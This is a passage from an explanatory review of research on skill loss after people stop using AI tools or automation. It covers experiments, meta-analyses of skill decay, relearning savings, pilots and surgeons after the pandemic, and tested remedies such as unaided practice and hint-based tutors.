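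People can also rely on a tool because they underrate themselves. *Offloading items from memory* describes research in which people who thought their memory was poor used outside aids more, even when their confidence was unrelated to how good their memory was. Together, these studies show that people often misjudge themselves, but they don't show that AI consistently makes people overconfident about working alone. To test that, researchers would have to ask long-term users and non-users to predict their unaided scores, then compare the predictions with the results.

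### Which explanations fit the evidence?

In the fraction experiments, performance dropped after ten minutes, which disuse can't explain. Reorganised work can't explain it either, because the participants had no schedules or colleagues that could have adapted. Missed practice and changed effort can explain the drop, but they are hard to tell apart, even though Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems and wrong answers separately. Someone who has practised less finds the problems harder and may skip them for that reason, not because they have become less patient.

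The chess course probably involved both as well, since students with the button played fewer games and seem to have learned less from each.

Kreitmeir and Raschky first reported a two-day dip during Italy's ChatGPT ban, but it did not appear in the overall results of their revised paper. A dip that short would fit the explanation that people were reorganising their work, because people don't lose and regain a skill in two days. In the revised paper they instead found a rise in beginners' activity, which none of the five explanations predicts.

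Wu's outages also fit reorganised work, because the fall in new trading programs looks more like delayed work than lost ability.

Low vigilance and changed effort can't fully explain the accountants' omissions, because people can't carry out a step they don't know exists, however careful they are or hard they try. Disuse is the more likely cause for those who had once done the work by hand, and missed learning for the others.

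The best evidence that skills fade from disuse is the pilots' trouble with radio beacons, which they had once learned to use. They knew the flight computer was off, so trusting it too much can't explain their mistakes.

The Polish doctors' detection rate probably fell too soon for disuse to be the cause. A lasting habit of low vigilance fits better, but the changes in patients and workload could account for the fall even if none of the five explanations applies.

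### Experiments that would separate them

A third group in the fraction experiment would help separate missed practice from changed effort. This group would spend the first ten minutes on an unrelated task, such as sorting pictures, and then take the same final test. If they did as badly as the former chatbot users, missed practice would be enough to explain the gap. If they did better, using the chatbot must have done some harm itself. Researchers could also pay a random half of each group for every correct answer in the final test. If payment closed the gap, the former chatbot users could solve the problems but had not been trying as hard.

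The same design would help with the map experiments. Florean and colleagues think that students who found routes by eye on highlighted maps had trouble giving up that method on plain ones. But these students also had less practice at holding places in memory. If the old method was interfering, a group that did an unrelated puzzle first should do better than the students who lost the highlighting, because it would have neither the old method nor the practice.

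Researchers could test the doctors with recorded colonoscopies. In one test, doctors would watch the video and look for growths themselves. In another, a circle would mark a spot and the doctor would say whether it was an adenoma. A doctor who has forgotten what adenomas look like should do badly on both. One who has only stopped searching carefully should do badly on the first and well on the second. Doctors who had never used the software would also have to take both tests, to provide *c*.

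A single test can't show whether people lost a skill through disuse or never learned it. Practice can help distinguish the two, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A firm in the accountants' position could give the same practice cases to staff who had done the work by hand before the software arrived and to staff who had not, and count how many cases each person needed before making no mistakes. Those who once knew the work should need fewer. The two groups would differ in age and experience, so the firm would also have to compare how fast they learned some other new task.

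When an employer withdraws an AI assistant, it could check whether performance falls because work had been reorganised around the tool. It could relax deadlines for a random half of its teams and give everyone a short, untimed skills test. If the teams with more time kept up the quality of their work and everyone did well on the test, the staff would need a new schedule more than retraining.

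## How fast do lost skills come back, and what keeps them?

Almost nobody has tracked how AI users' unaided performance changes over the weeks and months after they lose the tools. The best substitute is research on skills that people stopped practising for other reasons. On average, people lose about half of what they gained in training within 6 to 13 months, but they usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. Regular practice is the best-tested way to keep a skill, though researchers have tested it mainly on people learning resuscitation and surgery.

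Measuring how fast skills come back takes several unaided tests after the AI tool is removed, but most chatbot experiments give only one, minutes later. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people whose AI assistant was taken away did no worse on follow-up questions than people who had never had it, and those with less education did modestly better. They answered the questions right after the main task, so the study doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

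The longer studies don't help much either. Rani and colleagues infer from the start-of-session scores that people in the fake-news study partly recovered in the two weeks between sessions. The Norwegian doctors worked for months without their software but had no measurable loss to recover from. Italian novices still produced less code after the ChatGPT ban ended than before it began, but by then they had the tool back.

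### How quickly do unpractised skills fade?

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skills and knowledge that people had stopped using. People had lost almost nothing right after training, but after more than a year they had lost an average of 1.4 standard deviations. Someone average at the end of training would by then have ranked in about the bottom 8% of the original group. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed.

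Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills that involve movement, such as suturing or putting a golf ball.

| How researchers measured performance | Average loss per month without practice | Half the training gain gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | 6.5 months |
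| Speed | 0.06 | 13 months |
| A mixture of both | 0.06 | 11 months |

These rates are rough averages. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations but no clear straight-line relation between the loss and the time without practice. A firm could use the monthly figures to estimate when to offer a refresher course, but not to predict how an individual will do.

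The true losses may also be larger. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same research, includes 122 results in which people had improved after more than a week without practice, which is hard to believe. One likely reason is that people relearn during the test. A golfer who misses the first putt by two feet may get the other nine close to the hole, so the average of all ten understates how much the golfer had forgotten. Losses on the first attempt matter more in resuscitation, because a person whose heart has stopped depends on the first minute.

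People lost complex skills more slowly than simple ones, and real-world skills more slowly than laboratory ones. Tatel suggests that people remember complex skills better because learning them takes more attention and effort. But the laboratory tasks were also simpler, so the analysis can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of setting. Many of the tasks people give to chatbots are complex, which should slow the loss of skill, but also mental, which should speed it up. Neither meta-analysis gives a rate for skills such as writing a legal argument or designing a program.

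Most of this research also concerns beginners who had just finished a course. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports little data on fully qualified doctors. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 studies, a few of which compared beginners with experts. In one, 16 urologists did robotic surgery exercises before and after a six-week break. Accuracy fell in the whole group, but more among trainees than experts. In another, trainees who had learned a keyhole operation on a simulator still had the skill after 6 months but were back at their pre-training level after 18. The experts in that study performed equally well throughout, but they were operating every day, so the study doesn't show how long experts keep the skill without practice.

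### Why is relearning faster than learning?

In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then memorised the same lists again. He measured what he had kept by how much time he saved the second time. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula:

savings = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*

Here *L* is the time it took to learn something at first, and *L*ₜ is the time it takes to relearn it after a gap of length *t*. Suppose an accountant took ten hours to learn to prepare a depreciation schedule, left the job to software for years, and then needed four hours to relearn it. The savings are (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%. The accountant might still completely fail an unaided test on the first morning without the software, so a single test just after a tool is removed can make a loss look more permanent than it is.

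*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* reports a modern repetition of Ebbinghaus's experiment with very similar results, except that relearning after 31 days saved much less time than it had for Ebbinghaus. The researchers speculate that the new subject had learned more lists in between, which interfered with the old ones. If so, someone who has spent years learning a different way to do the same job may save less time when relearning the old way than someone who stopped doing the job.

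People also relearn physical skills faster than they first learned them. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe a study of ten first-year surgical trainees whose simulator scores fell significantly from the fourth month without practice. The trainees needed fewer sessions to regain their earlier scores than they had needed to reach them.

*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) measured both the loss of skill and the start of its recovery. The 25 medical students in the study had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification, then done almost none of it for a year. They were tested on closing a slit in a silicone tube with 12 tiny stitches. The table gives the median result at each stage.

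| | Just after the course | One year later | Second try, minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes | Back to the post-course level |
| Errors | 42 | 56 | About 5 more than after the course (could be chance) |
| Quality rating, out of 12 | 9 | 7 | Still about 1 point lower than after the course |

The students had kept about 76% of the speed they gained on the course and recovered the rest in one attempt. That attempt took half an hour, compared with eight hours for the course, a saving of about 93%. The true saving may be smaller, because they may have reached that speed before the course ended. Part of the apparent loss may be because the students warmed up before the original tests but not a year later. Quality came back more slowly than speed, so a hospital that only timed its returning surgeons would conclude too early that they had recovered.

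Someone who never had the skill has no savings. A new accountant who has only used the software needs the full ten hours, so *L*ₜ equals *L* and the formula gives zero. Two people can therefore have the same unaided score on the day a tool is removed and need very different amounts of training. This may partly explain why the accountants found relearning so laborious, since some of them may never have done the work by hand.

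Claims about fast relearning need a comparison with first-time learners, and many studies don't have one. In *Keeping Bystanders Active*, Maaß, Sense and colleagues (2019) asked 99 young German drivers to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) on a dummy. All had taken the first-aid course that Germany requires for a driving licence, on average almost four years earlier. At first, only 2% met the European standard. After a six-minute video and two minutes of practice, 81% did, and after personal feedback and a 45-minute break, 96% did. This looks like very fast relearning, but Maaß and colleagues didn't test anyone who had never taken the course, so they can't rule out that basic CPR is just easy to learn from a good video.

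### Pilots and surgeons after the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic grounded thousands of airline pilots, some for many months. Whitley and Kotoky (2021), in *Pilots haven't flown in months, and they're making mistakes*, describe one pilot who came back from sick leave, forgot to start the second engine and had to abandon the take-off. Another noticed almost too late, after seven months away, that the wheels weren't down for landing.

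Unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not properly set up to land, also became more common. FlightGlobal reports that the rate rose from about 10 to 15 per 1,000 flights before the pandemic to about 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May. Lost skill is unlikely to explain the whole increase. At Tatel and Ackerman's average rate, skill would fall by about 0.16 standard deviations in two months. If performance follows a bell curve, that would raise a rate of 12 per 1,000 only to about 18. Emptier skies and lighter aircraft had also changed the job. One specialist quoted in Aviation Week's *Airlines Choose Different Paths For Keeping Pilots Ready* blamed a lack of hand flying and thought a couple of simulator sessions could correct it.

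*The Role of Self-Study in Addressing Competency Decline Among Airline Pilots* (2024) surveyed 234 grounded pilots. Most concern beforehand was about losing manual skills, but those came back quickly. Pilots needed significantly longer to regain their command of procedures, their awareness of what was happening around them and their ability to manage a heavy workload. Pilots don't always judge their own skills well, but the pattern they reported matches the Casner experiment.

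Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested 24 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles for *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, an FAA study. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight for 12 to 24 months. Those who had been away seemed to have lost the most knowledge about how the flight computer and autopilot work and interact, but they still knew the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic patterns at Los Angeles. So a long break can also make people worse at using a tool, which an employer might overlook when bringing it back.

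However, half of all the pilots had trouble entering a holding pattern (a loop that aircraft fly while waiting) into the computer, whether or not they had been away. Without the regular flyers for comparison, the researchers might have attributed this to the break.

Cataract surgeons had a similar interruption. *Impact of cessation of regular cataract surgery during the COVID pandemic* reports that surgeons tore the thin membrane behind the eye's lens more often after nine months without regular operations, although their patients' predicted risk was about the same. The researchers suggest that lost skill may be the reason. They note that airline pilots must normally make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep flying, while British eye surgeons had no such rule. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe a survey in which only 11.6% of 232 British eye surgeons had a formal plan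 for their return to surgery.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining, describes a randomised trial of 87 children's healthcare workers in which one group practised at least monthly on a dummy that gave instant feedback and the other had ordinary training. A year later, far more of the monthly group's CPR met the trial's standard for excellence. Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* and concluded that spaced sessions generally preserve skill better than a single one, though several of the studies had weaknesses.

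Practice isn't always necessary to keep a skill. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 19 orthopaedic trainees learned to repair a torn knee cartilage on a simulator, then practised monthly, once or not at all. After six months none of the groups had got worse, though those who kept practising improved a little more. Six months may have been too short to show a loss in people who already had some experience of knee surgery.

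None of these trials gave people an AI assistant between practice sessions. A programmer who works by hand every Friday but uses an agent from Monday to Thursday may practise as much as the CPR group, or may leave the hard problems for the agent on Monday. Nobody has tested which happens, although regular unaided practice is the remedy that doctors' and pilots' organisations recommend most.

**Periodic unaided tests** can show who needs retraining, and they are also a form of practice. In Tatel's analysis, people who had taken an earlier test or had other occasional chances to use the skill lost accuracy more slowly, but their speed did not decline more slowly. In a programme that de Andres Crespo and colleagues describe, surgical trainees took a test every six months and had to retrain if they failed. They retained 92% of their skill on five keyhole-surgery tasks over two years, but the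 two-year analysis included only 33 of the 91 trainees and can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the retraining.

**Hints instead of answers.** This is the only remedy on the list that researchers have tested in a randomized trial with a chatbot and a later unaided exam. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm that GPT Base did to Turkish pupils. But those pupils were learning new material, so the result doesn't show that hints would stop an experienced accountant from forgetting old material.

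There is less direct evidence that assistants that wait until users have tried help them keep their skills. The scrambled-calculator experiment supports the idea. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles and the disc game in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who did more of their own thinking did better later, but they had chosen to think more. A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that answers at once or one that first asks for an attempt, then test both groups without an assistant a month later.

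The calculator studies offer some support for teaching a skill before people start using the tool. Doing so keeps people from missing the chance to learn the skill, but they can still lose it through disuse, as the pilots' trouble with radio beacons showed. If they need it again, they can relearn it faster for having learned it once. How they learn it may matter too. Schildt and colleagues' students who had learned from surgeons lost less speed over the year than those who had learned only from videos, but the groups were small, and all five students who dropped out had learned from videos.

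None of the studies described here used a later unaided test to check whether backup staff or written procedures help. EASA's *Practical scenario SKILL DECAY Flight and Cabin Crew* (2021) advises airlines not to pair two pilots who have both flown little for a long time, so that each crew includes someone in practice. An office could similarly keep one person on each team who regularly works without the assistant. Either that or a written list of the steps would have helped the accountants. The CPR video gives some indirect support for written procedures, because most participants pressed at a reasonable rate as soon as they had watched it. But chest compressions are simple, and a written procedure is less useful when the work requires judgment.

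| Remedy | Tested with a later unaided test? | Tested with AI users? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without the tool | Yes, up to a year later | No |
| Periodic unaided tests | Yes, up to two years later, but combined with retraining | No |
| Hints instead of answers | Yes, in an exam | Yes, with pupils learning maths |
| An attempt before any help | Only with calculators | Only by observing what users chose to do |
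| Teaching the skill first | Partly, in single lessons with calculators | No |
| Backup staff and written procedures | No, only recommended | No |

### When is practice worth the cost?

Practising without a tool takes time every month but helps only if the tool fails or disappears. In an invented example, a firm's ten accountants each spend two hours a month doing cases by hand, which is 240 hours a year in total. Losing the software would add 3,000 hours of work without this practice and 1,000 with it. If the firm expects to lose the software once in 20 years, practice saves an average of 100 hours a year, which is less than the time spent on it. If the firm expects to lose the software once in five years, practice saves an average of 400 hours a year and is worth doing.

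Real firms don't know these numbers. Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, an account of a workshop for people who train airline crews, reports that nobody could say how much skill loss was acceptable in a returning pilot, because the industry had never needed to work it out.

How much warning people get before losing a tool matters as much as how likely they are to lose it. If a firm has six months' notice that its assistant is going, staff can relearn the skills they need, and they can do so quickly because they retain some of what they once learned. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has only seconds to respond. Practice in advance is therefore most valuable where a tool can fail suddenly and mistakes do serious harm, even if failures are very rare. This is why regulators encourage pilots to practice flying by hand, although doing so has its own risks.

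Some skills may be safe to lose. Few engineers can still work out a square root by hand. If their calculators failed, they could wait or look up the method, and they would still know that the square root of 50 isn't 70. They would do better to spend their time on something other than practising square roots. The same could be true of a programmer who no longer remembers a library's exact commands, as long as they can still tell whether the finished program does the right thing.

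That condition excludes many skills. A doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma can't tell when the software has missed one, so losing the skill does harm even if the software never goes down. As long as a tool makes mistakes that matter, people need enough skill to check it.

A single firm can also safely drop a skill that the profession as a whole needs to keep, as the accountants' need for outside consultants suggests. A lost skill becomes harder to recover over time. People who once had it can relearn it quickly, but after they leave, their replacements will have to learn it from the beginning, perhaps with nobody to teach them.
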